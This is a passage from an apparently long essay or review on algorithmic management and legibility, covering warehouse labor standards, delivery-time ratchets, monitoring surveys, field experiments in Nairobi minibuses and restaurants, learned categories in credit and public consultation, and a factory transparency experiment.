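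Recommendations can also be useful without any apparent struggle for control. Crisis Text Line, a charity that connects people in distress with volunteer counselors, found that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict that a texter needed emergency help. Software moved such messages up the queue, and the response time for high-risk texters fell from 120 seconds to 39.

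Jarrahi and colleagues add two refinements to the labor-process view. Software can strengthen management as a whole while individual managers lose authority to it, so a supervisor who enforces a routing program may have no more say over it than the driver. They also argue that organizations adopt such systems fastest where the systems add to managers' power. Their example is retail scheduling software, which lets a store assign short shifts with little notice as customer demand changes. This reduces the idle hours the store pays for, but it leaves workers with unstable incomes, stress and conflicts with family life.

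### Standard times and how they tighten

Even a firm with no interest in controlling its workers needs standard times if it plans with software. A program cannot decide how many pickers to call in, or which orders will make the evening truck, without a duration for every job. A simple labor standard for the warehouse could look like this:

$$T=(1+r)(a+bd+cq)$$

Here *a* is the fixed time for reading the screen, finding the bin and scanning, *b* is the time per meter walked, *d* is the distance, *c* is the time per item, *q* is the number of items, and *r* is the rest allowance. If *a* is 14 seconds, *b* is 1 second and *c* is 3 seconds, fetching two tubes of toothpaste from 20 meters away takes 14 + 20 + 6 = 40 seconds of work. A rest allowance of 15 percent raises the standard to 46 seconds, or about 78 picks an hour. If the warehouse has 10,000 such picks in an eight-hour shift, the program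 will schedule 16 pickers.

Suppose that picks actually take 51 seconds because the aisles are crowded. The 16 pickers will finish only about 9,000 picks, and nearly 1,000 will miss the truck. The firm can update the standard and call in two more people, or it can push the 16 to work faster.

The standard can also tighten without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the firm updates it every month to the average time on record, and pickers who miss it risk a warning. To be safe, they aim to beat it by 5 percent. If *S<sub>t</sub>* is the standard in month *t*, and *F* is the fastest time that pickers can manage by any means, then

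$$S_{t+1}=\max(F,\;0.95\,S_t)$$

Over three updates, the standard falls from 46 seconds to 43.7, then 41.5, then 39.4, which is less than the 40 seconds the work takes at a normal pace without rest. To keep up, pickers have to run, skip the check for damaged goods or climb a rack instead of fetching a ladder. The scanner records the shorter time but not the shortcut, so the next standard is based on times achieved with shortcuts. The decline ends only at *F*, where the standard is performatively stable, like the three-minute delivery schedule once the driver had learned to meet it.

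This loop depends on a penalty that makes workers aim to beat the standard time, on updates based on their recorded times, and on records that leave out how they saved the time. If any one of these is missing, the loop weakens or stops. A firm avoids it by setting times from observation of the proper method, as Taylor recommended. Workers also avoid it if they agree to hold back, which Taylor complained about. Economists call the problem the ratchet effect and have studied it in Soviet factories, where managers avoided beating the plan by much because planners would raise the next target.

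The best-known modern case is Chinese food delivery. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu published "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", an investigation of the platforms Meituan and Ele.me. It reported that the maximum time allowed for a three-kilometer delivery fell from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. Riders described running red lights and riding against traffic to avoid penalties for lateness. The platforms then included these fast trips in the data they used to estimate how long a delivery should take.

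We can be fairly confident that time limits fell while riders broke traffic rules to meet them. But we don't know how much of the 22-minute reduction came from the loop, because the magazine could not inspect the algorithms and better dispatching could also have shortened delivery times.

Both platforms responded within days. Ele.me announced a button that let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer, and Meituan promised riders eight minutes of leeway. In July 2021 Chinese government agencies told platforms not to hold riders to the "strictest algorithm" and to relax delivery times. Meituan then disclosed that it calculated four estimates for each delivery and gave the rider the longest. It later said it would phase out fines for lateness by the end of 2025. Using the longest estimate makes fast trips less likely to shorten the time limit, and ending the fines removes one reason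 to ride dangerously. Riders may still hurry if the platform ranks them by punctuality or they need more orders to earn a living.

### How common are these tools?

Estimates of how common algorithmic management is vary widely, mostly because surveys use different questions. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarizes a survey, published in 2025, of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90 percent said their firm used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The figure was 81 percent in France, 78 percent in both Germany and Spain, 76 percent in Italy and 40 percent in Japan.

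The definition is very broad. It covers 15 uses of software, including allocating work schedules and tracking working hours, and it counts tools that only collect data, so a firm with an electronic time clock would qualify. American firms also stand out on stricter tests, since more than three-quarters of US managers reported ten or more of the 15 uses. In the four European countries, 69 percent of firms used software to instruct workers and 67 percent to monitor them, but only 35 percent to evaluate them.

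Intrusive tools are less common in most of the countries. Across all six, 14 percent of firms used software to sanction poor performance and 23 percent used it to reward good performance. The United States is again an exception. In that country, 55 percent of firms monitor what workers say, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a statement by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD.

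Surveys of workers produce lower figures. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, reports that 42.3 percent of EU workers were subject to algorithmic management in the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, from 27 percent in Greece to 70 percent in Denmark. A Eurobarometer poll put the share at 51.3 percent, while a survey of enterprises found algorithmic management in only 14.5 percent of firms. Even the 42.3 percent may include fairly light use. Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, includes workers who say that a program does the task in question "to some extent" in its data on the same survey, *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026).

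The largest recent survey described in Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* had 70,316 respondents across all EU member states in 2024 and 2025. The JRC, the European Commission's research center, reports based on this survey that employers commonly use digital tools to monitor working hours and entry to the workplace, and that algorithmic management is less widespread but still significant.

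Platforms use algorithmic management most heavily. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) reports on a survey of people who work online through platforms. Three-quarters reported constant time tracking, two-thirds reported monitoring of their communications, and half reported surveillance of their screens. These findings do not apply to the many employees whose only contact with algorithmic management is a computer-generated rota.

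### Injury and strain

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024), a research organization, surveyed American workers about electronic monitoring of their productivity. Those who were monitored more intensively reported more anxiety and more pressure to work faster than they felt was safe. They also reported more injuries in the past year, especially ones that required medical attention or time off. These differences remained after statistical adjustment. In Europe, Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) links algorithmic management to higher job demands, especially more intense work.

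Neither result shows that the software caused the harm. Employers may monitor most closely in jobs that were already fast and dangerous, and a worker who has been hurt may remember more pressure. A more convincing study would compare warehouses that changed their quotas with similar ones that did not, before and after the change.

The argument over warehouses centers on Amazon. In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's labor committee, under Bernie Sanders, reported that the company's warehouses had recorded over 30 percent more injuries than the industry average in 2023. They also cited an internal company study linking the speed of work to injuries. Amazon replied that the report was selective and out of date, that a later internal review had found the study's method unsound, and that its injury rates had improved since 2019. The rates could have improved and still be above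 average. But a high rate may also have causes other than quotas, such as the layout of the buildings or more careful reporting, so the industry comparison alone doesn't settle whether the speed of work caused the injuries.

Managers who use the software have mixed views of it. In the OECD survey, 60 percent said it improved the quality of their decisions, mainly because they had more information and could decide faster and more independently. Nearly two-thirds had at least one concern about it, and 27 percent thought it did not adequately protect workers' physical and mental health. Almost nine in ten said their firm had some safeguard, most often guidelines, but the OECD notes that more research is needed on whether these work.

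### Is Taylor the right comparison?

Many writers call algorithmic management "digital Taylorism". Stark and Vanden Broeck think the label hides what is new about it. Taylor wanted to supervise workers inside a factory, but many of the people a platform depends on are outside the firm. Stark and Vanden Broeck say that platforms co-opt people instead of commanding them as a factory does. For example, a buyer who rates a seller on eBay helps to discipline him, though eBay has neither hired her nor given her any authority.

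They also deny that this software standardizes people as Taylor did. A music service groups listeners by thousands of variables and constantly regroups them, so someone about to go for a morning run may have more in common with another runner than with herself half an hour earlier. Responsibility is also less clear than in a factory with a chain of command, because a platform can blame the ratings, the users or the algorithm. The OECD survey suggests that ordinary firms have a similar problem, since the managers' most common concern, cited by 28 percent, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision.

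Stark and Vanden Broeck accept that one company can combine several styles of management, and they find that scientific management is still used in Amazon's distribution centers. So their objection applies mainly to platforms and consumer services, not to the warehouse example. Food delivery falls in between. Meituan is a platform that depends on ratings from customers it does not employ, but it also gave riders a time for each trip and penalized them for missing it, as a manager following Taylor might have done. A platform can therefore keep finding new ways to sort its customers while holding its workers to a standard time.

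The labor-process view applies less to software whose users earn no wage from it. A music service can't set quotas for its listeners or dismiss them, and an assistant on someone's own computer can't do this to its user either. Agre's argument, however, doesn't require an employer. For example, the people in front of the public display were passers-by, and they wanted to know which movements it could recognize.

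## The view that being legible is worth the cost

Defenders of legibility think people often have good reason to want a state or an employer to read them correctly, as Agre's passers-by wanted the display to. A woman without a birth certificate may be unable to prove her age, inherit a field or register to vote. A supervisor who can't tell who did what may give the best shifts to his friends, and an honest cashier comes under the same suspicion as one who steals. Defenders accept that being seen has drawbacks, but they add that being unseen also harms people, mostly those without powerful friends.

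### Who is in charge where the state cannot see

DeLong uses a Roman example to argue that an emperor who does not know what happens in the countryside cannot hold a landlord to a contract. In 542 the emperor Justinian complained that great landowners were hiring away soldiers he had trained to guard the frontiers and using them as private enforcers. One such landowner was Flavius Apion. In a letter DeLong quotes at Cato Unbound, a tenant called Anoup tells Flavius that his cattle have died and that he has had to borrow 15 gold coins. Anoup was legally a free man with a lease, but he calls himself a slave and begs for mercy.

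DeLong also acknowledges that Flavius had headed Justinian's own bureaucracy, so a better register of leases would have gone to the man it was supposed to restrain.

*Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024), a study of colonial Mexico, describes a similar mechanism. Rulers who know little about a district's economy often let local elites run the district, giving up revenue and control. When rulers know more, they can check on these elites and have more reason to replace them with officials. This supports DeLong's view of who loses power when a state knows more. It doesn't show that peasants gain, because officials may demand as much as the local elites did.

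In the same Cato Unbound discussion, the libertarian economist Donald Boudreaux asks an awkward question for libertarians, which is why individual freedom didn't flourish under premodern states if those states knew so little about their subjects. He also notes that American lenders use Social Security numbers to tell borrowers apart, which makes it easier for him to get credit from strangers. He is unsure whether this benefit is worth the cost of the Social Security system, and he suspects that private firms would have invented a similar number.

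### Registration as a right

The historian Simon Szreter, in *The right of registration*, treats an official record of a person's existence as something the state owes them. Nearly every state has endorsed a right to registration at birth by ratifying the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Many of the poorest countries still have no comprehensive register, and Szreter argues that this makes it hard for poor people to use their legal rights.

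His main historical case is England. From 1538, according to *Registration of Identities in Early Modern English Parishes*, the new Protestant church registered baptisms, marriages and burials in every parish of England and Wales. History & Policy (2013), a website where historians write about current policy, describes the system as probably in part a scheme to weaken the property rights of religious nonconformists. But at the end of the century Elizabeth I created a system of poor relief that gave people a right to support from their parish. A widow who asked for relief might have to show that she belonged there, and her marriage entry could help prove it.

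Registers in the English colonies support this reading. Many colonists wanted registers in order to make property more secure, but whether an entry entitled people to relief also mattered. Szreter also thinks that registration and relief together helped England's economy develop. That is harder to establish because England differed from its neighbors in many other ways.

Szreter edited a book on the subject, *Registration and Recognition* (2012), with Keith Breckenridge, a historian of South Africa. For much of the twentieth century, the South African state put little effort into recording the births and deaths of Black people, but it fingerprinted Black workers to control where they lived and worked. The police could easily identify these workers, who gained few claims on the state in return. In England, people could use the register themselves, and that seems to explain more of the difference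 between the two countries than how much each state knew.

Szreter says that the book's contributors found surprisingly little direct connection between the history of registration and the rise of human rights. Registration is still highly contentious in Africa, India and China. One reason is that a register can shut people out when it fails to recognize them, which has happened to some recipients of biometric welfare payments in India.

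### What round ages can say about a government

The political scientists Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang compared countries in *Legibility and the Informational Foundations of State Capacity* (2017) to find out whether legible populations usually get better government, which historical cases can't show. They measured legibility by the mistakes that censuses make about age, because they needed a measure that did not depend on a government's own claims.

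If a woman doesn't know exactly how old she is, she or the census taker will probably guess a round number. The census then contains too many people aged 30, 35 and 40, and too few aged 31 or 39. Broadstreet's *State capacity*, a blog post about research on the history of states, explains that several recent studies use this pattern, known as age heaping. A common way to measure it is the Myers index:

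$$M=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{d=0}^{9}\left|p_d-10\right|$$

Here *p<sub>d</sub>* is the percentage of people whose reported age ends in the digit *d*, adjusted because younger people usually outnumber older ones. If every digit has its expected 10 percent, the index is 0. If 28 percent of ages end in 0, 20 percent in 5, and 6.5 percent in each of the other eight digits, the index is 28. This means that at least 28 percent of people would need a different last digit to make the distribution even.

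Lee and Zhang's paper draws on 370 censuses from 1960 to 2012, according to *Lee, Zhang*, a set of study notes on Knowt. Lee and Zhang predicted that states with more accurate age data would be better at taxation and providing public goods, and they found this association.

The association could have several causes. Economic historians also use age heaping to measure numeracy, and children who go to school are more likely to learn their exact age. Since schools are a public good, better public services may lead to more accurate ages, as well as the reverse. Parents also have more reason to register a birth when the certificate entitles the child to something. And a competent civil service will probably run both a better census and better clinics. Controlling for income and education can reduce these problems but can't rule out unmeasured causes.

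Other research supports the link with taxes more strongly than the link with services. Vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, in *No taxation without informational foundation*, combine cross-national statistics with detailed histories of Argentina and Chile, and conclude that better information helps states develop the capacity to tax. But a government can spend the extra money on its army instead of services. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), which examines Napoleon's land register in France, argues that the effects may remain local when politics is unstable.

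Jonathan Phillips, in *Measuring State Self-Legibility in the Digital Age*, asked what happens when a school or clinic becomes more legible to its own government. His preliminary answer was "not much". More encouragingly, Broadstreet reports that countries that had land registers when they became democracies provided better public goods afterward. Perhaps governments use what they know to benefit people mainly when voters can punish them for failing to, although the land register finding is also a correlation.

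### Tracking minibuses in Nairobi

Experiments on monitoring at work can separate cause from correlation much better. One of the best took place in Nairobi, where many people commute in privately owned minibuses called matatus. The owner sets a daily revenue target, about $31 on average, and pays for repairs. The driver keeps whatever he earns above the target. A driver stuck in traffic can therefore take a bumpy shortcut off his licensed route, keep the extra fares and leave the owner to pay for any damage.

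Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2021), in *Monitoring in Target Contracts*, put tracking devices in 255 minibuses, each its owner's only minibus. They randomly chose 126 owners to see the data in a phone app for six months. The app showed where the vehicle was, how far it had gone and how long its engine had been on, with alerts for speeding and sharp braking. The other 129 owners could not see the data. The researchers told drivers in both groups about the device, but not whether the owner had access to the data. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from what owners could see rather than from the tracker itself.

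By the sixth month, owners with the app were spending $2 a day less on repairs, a fall of 46 percent. Their profits were about 12 percent higher in the fourth and fifth months, enough to pay for the $125 device in under three months. The trial later appeared in a journal as *Monitoring in Small Firms* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2024). UC Santa Cruz's *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies* (2024) gives similar figures for that version, with repair costs down about 45 percent and profits up almost 14 percent. Owners also lowered the daily target by about 5 percent.

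Drivers fared less well. They earned about as much as before, but by the end they were working almost an hour and a half longer each day, in a job that already took 14 hours. Kelley and colleagues used a model to estimate what the arrangement was worth to each side over time. The owner gained about $41 and the driver lost about $31, or 7 percent of what the job was worth to him beyond his alternatives. In a different version of the estimate both sides gain, but only if drivers found the new working day easier than the old one, which the researchers think unlikely given the longer hours.

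Almost all the drivers who answered a later survey still said they preferred driving with the tracker (96 percent in the working paper, 98 percent in the university's account). That figure may be too high, because only 60 percent of drivers responded and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. But at least part of the preference makes sense, because Schönholzer says careful drivers had trouble convincing suspicious owners that they were careful. The tracker made their driving legible, which helped them prove it. Without a tracker, a driver can't offer to treat the vehicle gently in exchange for a lower target, because the owner has no way to check.

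The university lists public safety among the possible benefits, but the results give little support for this. Kelley's blog post on the trial, *Bad incentives put the brakes on firm growth*, reports that speeding, sharp braking and other unsafe driving did not become less frequent, even though the app alerted owners to it. Bumpy shortcuts were what cost owners money. When the researchers paid some drivers $6 a day to drive safely, those drivers' speeding alerts fell by 33 percent and sharp braking by 17 percent.

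### Catching theft in restaurants

Matatu drivers were supposed to hand over everything they had collected if they missed the target, but they often kept some. Kelley found that the amount they withheld fell by about $1 a day, or 16 percent, when owners had the app. Restaurants have a similar problem. A server might cancel a bill after the customer has paid in cash and keep the money.

In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied theft and sales at 392 restaurants belonging to five firms that adopted theft-detection software. The restaurants adopted it at different times, so the researchers could use a method called difference-in-differences. If sales rise by 9 percent at a restaurant after it installs the software, and by 2 percent over the same period at restaurants still waiting for it, the estimated effect of the software is 7 percentage points.

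The estimated increase in revenue was about 7 percent, according to *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud*, an announcement from WashU, Pierce's university. Theft also fell. The abstract of the published version of *Cleaning House* attributes both changes mainly to workers changing their behavior rather than to firms replacing them.

The firms and many of their workers gained. In the journal version, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) report that workers' legitimate earnings from tips rose substantially. Workers who had been stealing lost that income, so the rise in tips doesn't show that the staff as a whole took home more.

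This is good evidence, but it is weaker than the Kenyan trial because firms rather than researchers decided when each restaurant got the software. If firms had started with restaurants that were also getting better managers, the software's estimated effect would have included some of the managers' effect. The 2013 paper argues that the exact timing was probably unrelated to how a restaurant was doing.

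### Seeing people better or making them alike

Defenders of legibility often move from one kind of benefit to a separate one. The first comes from knowing more about what people are or do. The second comes from making people alike, so that they do things the same way, much as foresters gained from planting uniform spruce.

The restaurant study supports the first kind of gain. The software searched sales data for signs of theft without requiring servers to wait on tables in a standard way. It did depend on earlier standardization, because a program can search only bills that tills have recorded in a common form. Lee and Zhang's measure is also about seeing, since a census can record people's ages accurately however differently they live.

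In the Kenyan trial, owners kept the same kind of contract and imposed no new method of driving, but their drivers stayed on average about 400 meters closer to the licensed route than the other drivers did. The savings on repairs probably came largely from this. The owners benefited from the information mostly because it let them change what drivers did. Employers often want better information for this purpose, so it is wrong to think of it as a gentle alternative to changing people.

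None of these studies shows that making people alike is worthwhile. The case for doing so rests more on coordination. Boudreaux thinks common names and measures make it easier for strangers to coordinate. But that may require only a common system of labels. Timothy B. Lee's example at Cato Unbound is the internet, where every computer has an address in the same format. People can still have several identities online or decline to identify themselves.

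Labels can also make people more alike. Scott replies to his critics with the example of Batavia, now Jakarta, where Dutch officials labeled a group with fluid loyalties and mixed customs "Chinese" and gave it its own zone, courts, schools and headmen. After about 60 years, Scott says, this largely fictitious category had become an identity that people lived by. In the same reply, he grants that a standard category can also free people, as when revolutionary France replaced the medieval estates with citizens with equal rights.

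### The objection that such studies count only what the system measures

Critics of monitoring reply that these studies mostly count what the system already measures. Software that looks for certain kinds of theft will show a drop in those kinds, even if some workers have switched to others it can't detect. A server who rushes customers out to free the table may raise this month's sales but drive away regulars. The same problem affects comparisons between countries. A state that records ages well probably also keeps better records of its schools, so part of the association between accurate age records and public goods could come from better record-keeping.

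Defenders can answer that the main results in Kenya came from what owners and drivers reported, not from the tracker, which recorded location, movement and engine time. Owners reported repair costs and what drivers handed over, and drivers separately reported the fares they had collected. Self-reports can be wrong, but the relation between reported revenue and distance driven was similar in the groups with and without access to the app, which suggests that access did not change how drivers reported. The tracker data also showed that drivers worked longer hours and that unsafe driving did not fall, drawbacks that supporters of monitoring might have preferred to overlook.

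This is a good answer for the Kenyan trial but a weaker one for the restaurants, where the findings depend much more on the firms' own data. Even in Kenya, the tracker could record a driver's fifteenth hour of work but not its effect on his health or family. Researchers could test the critics' objection directly by collecting data on outcomes that the monitoring system does not record, such as drivers' injuries or how many restaurant customers return.

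## The view that learned models adapt to people instead

Beckmann's assistants sorted trees into five sizes because calculating every tree's volume by hand would have taken too long. With a computer, a forester could keep a separate estimate for each tree and would have less reason to plant identical spruce in rows. The same may be true of people. On this view, the older cases are a poor guide because officials and engineers could use only a few rigid categories. A program that learns from data can use thousands of narrow ones and revise them as behavior changes, so its owner can predict people accurately without making them alike.

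Fourcade and Gordon (2020), in *Learning Like a State*, put the claim most directly, although they criticize the governments it describes. They write that it is "no longer necessary to flatten society to make it legible", because software can find categories in the data it collects. They illustrate this with cities. The planners of Brasília and Chandigarh separated areas for living, working and leisure, and made the streets wide enough for the heaviest traffic they expected. On Toronto's waterfront, Sidewalk Labs, an affiliate of Google, instead wanted sensors to record how people used a street before software gave the space to cyclists, pedestrians or priority vehicles. The company abandoned the project, so we don't know whether such a district would have suited the people living in it.

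### Fixed and learned categories

In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) call the use of machine learning to organize social, economic and political life "high-tech modernism." The name echoes Scott's high modernism, and they think the two have a lot in common. In both, an organization sorts people into categories and acts on the result, and its leaders decide what the sorting is for. For example, social media companies choose programs that keep users scrolling, while Amazon focuses more on getting them to buy.

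The main change is that learned categories leave out less. Netflix places each viewer in one of more than 2,000 "microcommunities" and matches her with a selection from thousands of subgenres. Her choices move her from one group to another and could in principle lead the software to create a new one. Farrell and Fourcade add that bureaucracies tend to treat people as the same, whereas learned scores rank them, which encourages competition.

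The delivery firm can show why narrower categories fit better. Suppose that four drivers take 2, 3, 4 and 5 minutes per stop on average. If the program allows everyone 3.5 minutes, the average squared error is 1.25. If it puts the two fast drivers in one group and the two slow ones in another, the error falls to 0.25, and with a separate time for each driver it is 0. In general,

$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid g)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[y\mid g]\big)$$

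Here *y* is a driver's time and *g* is her group. The left side is the error from using one time for everyone. The first term on the right is the error that remains within groups, and the last term is the error that grouping removes.

The firm could also eliminate the error by training all four drivers to take 3.5 minutes. Narrow categories make this unnecessary for accurate planning, but the firm may still want uniform drivers, for example because they are easier to replace.

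Narrow categories also rest on less data. If the standard deviation of a driver's stop times is 2 minutes, the average of 100 stops will typically be off by 0.2 minutes, but the average of four stops will typically be off by 1 minute. So the program will describe regular drivers well and newcomers badly.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, make a more general version of this point. Developers train statistical models to do well on average, which means accepting worse performance in rare situations, and a model's output may not show that a situation is rare. They cite the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who compared software with officials who deal with the public. An official who gets an unusual case can use it to rethink what the policy means, while a trained program applies the boundary it has already learned, sometimes with great confidence.

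According to Farrell and Shalizi, companies can change their advertising models quickly, but the largest language models cost so much to train that developers update them far less often. An assistant may have some parts that change quickly and others that change slowly. In the system that Shaikh and colleagues built, a user can correct a note about herself at once, but any assumptions the underlying model makes about wedding guests in general stay the same until its developer retrains it or adds an instruction.

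### Describing people in words

Even a system with thousands of categories records only what it can detect. A music service logs which songs a listener chose, but not whether she was working or seeing friends. Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues argue in *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) that language models could supply some of this missing context.

This view builds on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's idea of thick description, which explains what an action means to the people involved. A thin description gives only the observable facts. For example, Trobriand Islanders used to cross dangerous waters in small boats to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A ledger would record the trades but not that the objects stood for achievement and social standing. Large organizations have mostly relied on thin descriptions because thick ones took trained people a long time to write.

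Kommers and colleagues suggest starting with qualitative coding, a method from social science. A researcher looking for distress in social media posts might write a paragraph on how enraged people use punctuation, then score each post from 0 to 3. An expert now has to write new instructions for every study. They propose having a language model write the instructions for each new situation and apply them, while professional coders check a sample. A delivery firm might use such a system to read drivers' notes and learn that the long stops are visits to people who live alone.

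This is a position paper and contains no test. Kommers and colleagues say it is still open whether language models can write such descriptions about as well as people, and whether a computer system can act on them without losing the context. I think the second problem is harder than it may appear, because the paragraph about punctuation ends up as a number from 0 to 3, and the delivery program would likewise need a figure in minutes.

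They also list harms that could come from success or failure. A system that is supposed to end standardization might only hide it by applying one culture's standard everywhere. A government could use the same tools to search personal data for disloyal thoughts.

### Credit scores and hidden feedback

Farrell and Fourcade think that learned categories take away people's chance to respond knowingly to how they are classified. Under cruder categories, people who know how an organization classifies them can accept the label, dispute it or try to get around it, and officials may revise it in response. With learned categories, software observes how people react and reclassifies them without their knowledge, so the model still gets feedback, but people don't give it deliberately.

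The main example for this view is American lending. Until the 1970s, lenders routinely judged applicants by sex, race or marital status, or by whether they lived in a poor and usually Black neighborhood (redlining). After the law forbade such discrimination, lenders turned to statistical scores for individual borrowers. Machine learning later added much weaker signals, such as the average battery level of an applicant's phone.

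This was a form of refitting, because lenders replaced a crude description of a neighborhood with a closer description of a person. A reliable borrower on a redlined street could gain from it. But anyone could see redlining on a map, and the residents shared a grievance, while a borrower with a low score may not know what lowered it or who else is in the same position. Farrell and Fourcade add that racial disparities survived and became harder to see. In their history, individual scoring took off only once the crude categories were illegal, which suggests that better methods alone were not enough.

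The economist and investor William Janeway has a further doubt about such signals. In his published response to the essay (Janeway 2023, *High-Tech Modernism*), he warns that larger datasets contain many more chance correlations, which makes causes harder to find. Even a correlation that holds up can mislead. If poorer applicants carry older phones, for instance, a lender that looks at battery levels may be measuring poverty indirectly.

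But the contrast between visible old categories and hidden new ones is slightly overstated. In nineteenth-century Chicago, the owners of grain elevators bought from farmers by grade, then mixed in just enough good grain for poorer grain to pass as a better grade. Farmers felt cheated but, as Farrell and Shalizi note, struggled to explain how such a technical system hurt them. Fourcade and Gordon describe disabled people in Idaho who lost some of their Medicaid benefits when the state adopted a new budget tool. It took four years and a class action with 4,000 plaintiffs to trace the losses to a series of mistakes in a simple spreadsheet.

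With machine learning, a category may also change before anyone can challenge it. Fourcade and Gordon point out that American administrative law treats a rule as fixed, while an algorithm can change with new data. They cite a proposal that agencies compare decisions made with AI against decisions made by people. Citizens can also push back without understanding the categories. Janeway notes that Uber and Airbnb ran into existing rules on transportation and hospitality, and that regulators were examining whether gig workers are employees.

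### Detailed models with fixed goals

A government can learn a great deal about people and still want to change them. Fourcade and Gordon describe a style of government whose ideal is a society in which events are "aligned to the state's models and predictions". Such a government can accept differences between people as long as each person does what it wants, and a detailed model can help it find out what will influence each of them. In China's plans for social credit, as Fourcade and Gordon describe them, officials would score people and companies against an ideal of trustworthiness that would stay fixed even as the scores changed with people's behavior.

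More data also can't correct a badly chosen target. Italian officials experimented with an "income meter" that compared what people spent with the income they declared. It could catch a shopkeeper who hid cash sales, but not a billionaire with an offshore trust, whose spending would never exceed his declared income. In the United States, a tool meant to predict health needs turned out to predict health costs. Updates might improve such a tool's predictions of costs, but it would still miss sick people who had received little care.

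### Which objections reach the record

Some objections are not about accuracy. If parents say that poverty should not count as a sign of child abuse, making the prediction more accurate does not address their objection. Pandey and Saxena (2026) studied such objections in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*. They argue that when public agencies consult people about AI, the agencies record the input that fits their forms and filter out the input that would restrict the agencies most. Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap.

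They studied 22 documents from three American cases, including contracts, evaluations, ordinances and press reports. For each document they asked:

- whose voice appears, and in what form
- what words describe the public's contribution
- what words justify the decision
- where in the document the public appears
- what people said elsewhere that the document omits

Both researchers coded all 22 documents and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not report how often they had agreed.

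The first case is a tool in Allegheny County that scores families when someone reports suspected child abuse. The county's FAQ mentions six meetings about the project, and its process evaluation names staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge as participants. None of the documents lists participants from the families whose data the tool uses, and none mentions the objection about poverty that other researchers had heard from affected families.

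Detroit residents opposed renewing a contract for police facial recognition. The organizer Tawana Petty told the city council that the technology was racially biased, and that mostly white cities were banning it while Detroit used it on Black residents. A councilmember replied that crime victims wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract. Pandey and Saxena argue that the discussion reduced a charge of racial surveillance to one preference among others.

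Pandey and Saxena treat Oakland as a partial exception. Its council may not approve surveillance technology until it has considered a privacy commission's advice and found that the benefits outweigh the costs. They credit the exception to a legal power of refusal, an outside body, a burden of proof on the city and yearly reports. Even so, a later lawsuit accused the police of withholding documents that the commission had requested.

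Three cases can't show how common the trap is, and all three come from American cities or counties with organized opposition. Pandey and Saxena reply that they chose the cases to show a mechanism under different conditions. They add that a single well-designed consultation would refute their argument if it gave people real control without outside legal authority. That is a fair test, but they looked for such a case only in the literature they reviewed.

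The Detroit evidence is also weaker than the rest. The account of the vote relies on a report by the broadcaster WDET instead of the council's minutes, so it can't show what the official record left out. Councilmembers may also have understood Petty and disagreed with her.

People, not learned models, wrote all of these documents, but the study still matters here because a model's owner decides which complaints count as data. Software could make the filtering worse. Farrell and Shalizi cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who argued in 2024 that language models are good at finding common themes in public comments but poor at spotting rare and unexpected ones. Newer models may do better.

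### When it pays to correct the model

This view holds only if correcting the model costs its owner less than changing people does. Netflix loses little by learning that a viewer likes obscure westerns, and a lender with a more accurate score can profit by avoiding bad loans. The delivery firm can change a three to a five in its program for almost nothing, but it must then pay for the extra time on every round. Supporters of the view therefore have to count the cost of what the owner must do differently once the model is right, as well as the cost of computing.

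They also have to show that the updated model does not learn from people it has already changed, as the delivery program would once the driver had learned to hurry. The firm could test for this by switching off the countdown on a few randomly chosen rounds. If stops get longer on those rounds, the firm has been fitting its program to the effects of its own countdown. If they stay short, the driver may always have been quick, or she may have lost the habit of chatting. The firm would need records from before the countdown to tell which.

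## Does standardization lose knowledge that matters for results?

Suppose the delivery firm lets its driver change the order of her stops. Some of her changes will save time because she knows when the school traffic starts, but others will waste it because she has misjudged a distance or wants to finish near home. Scott's argument about practical knowledge suggests that firms often lose more than they gain by forbidding such changes, but his evidence comes mostly from failed plans and workers in disputes. The evidence from experiments and personnel records in ordinary workplaces is more mixed.

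### Curtains around an assembly line

Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a huge mobile phone factory in southern China. Managers could see across the floor, and charts at the stations showed how to do each task. Three Chinese-born students took jobs on the lines without telling their co-workers they were researchers. The other workers soon taught them faster methods and told them to go back to the official ones whenever a manager came near.

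In one job, workers put bar-code labels and protective covers on circuit boards. The official method was to label and cover the boards one at a time, then take each board out of its rack again to scan it. The workers instead scanned the labels on the roll before applying them, so they handled each board only once. One student estimated that they could apply the labels at least four times as fast this way.

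Workers earned a flat rate per shift, so these shortcuts didn't raise their pay. They kept the shortcuts secret and left the suggestion boxes empty because explaining a shortcut took time and could get them into trouble. A training coordinator who had started on the lines said workers also lacked the kind of data managers wanted as proof.

Bernstein then ran an experiment on lines making data cards, which connect computers to a mobile network. He chose two lines at random and had curtains hung around them for five months. Each line had a day shift and a night shift, so he could compare four line-shifts behind curtains with 28 in the open. The curtains hid how people worked, but managers could still follow every line's output on their computers.

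Average output behind the curtains rose from 216.0 defect-free units an hour to 240.0. On the other lines it fell slightly, from 219.1 to 218.2. A difference-in-differences calculation, as in the restaurant study, gives the estimated effect:

$$(240.0-216.0)-(218.2-219.1)=24.9$$

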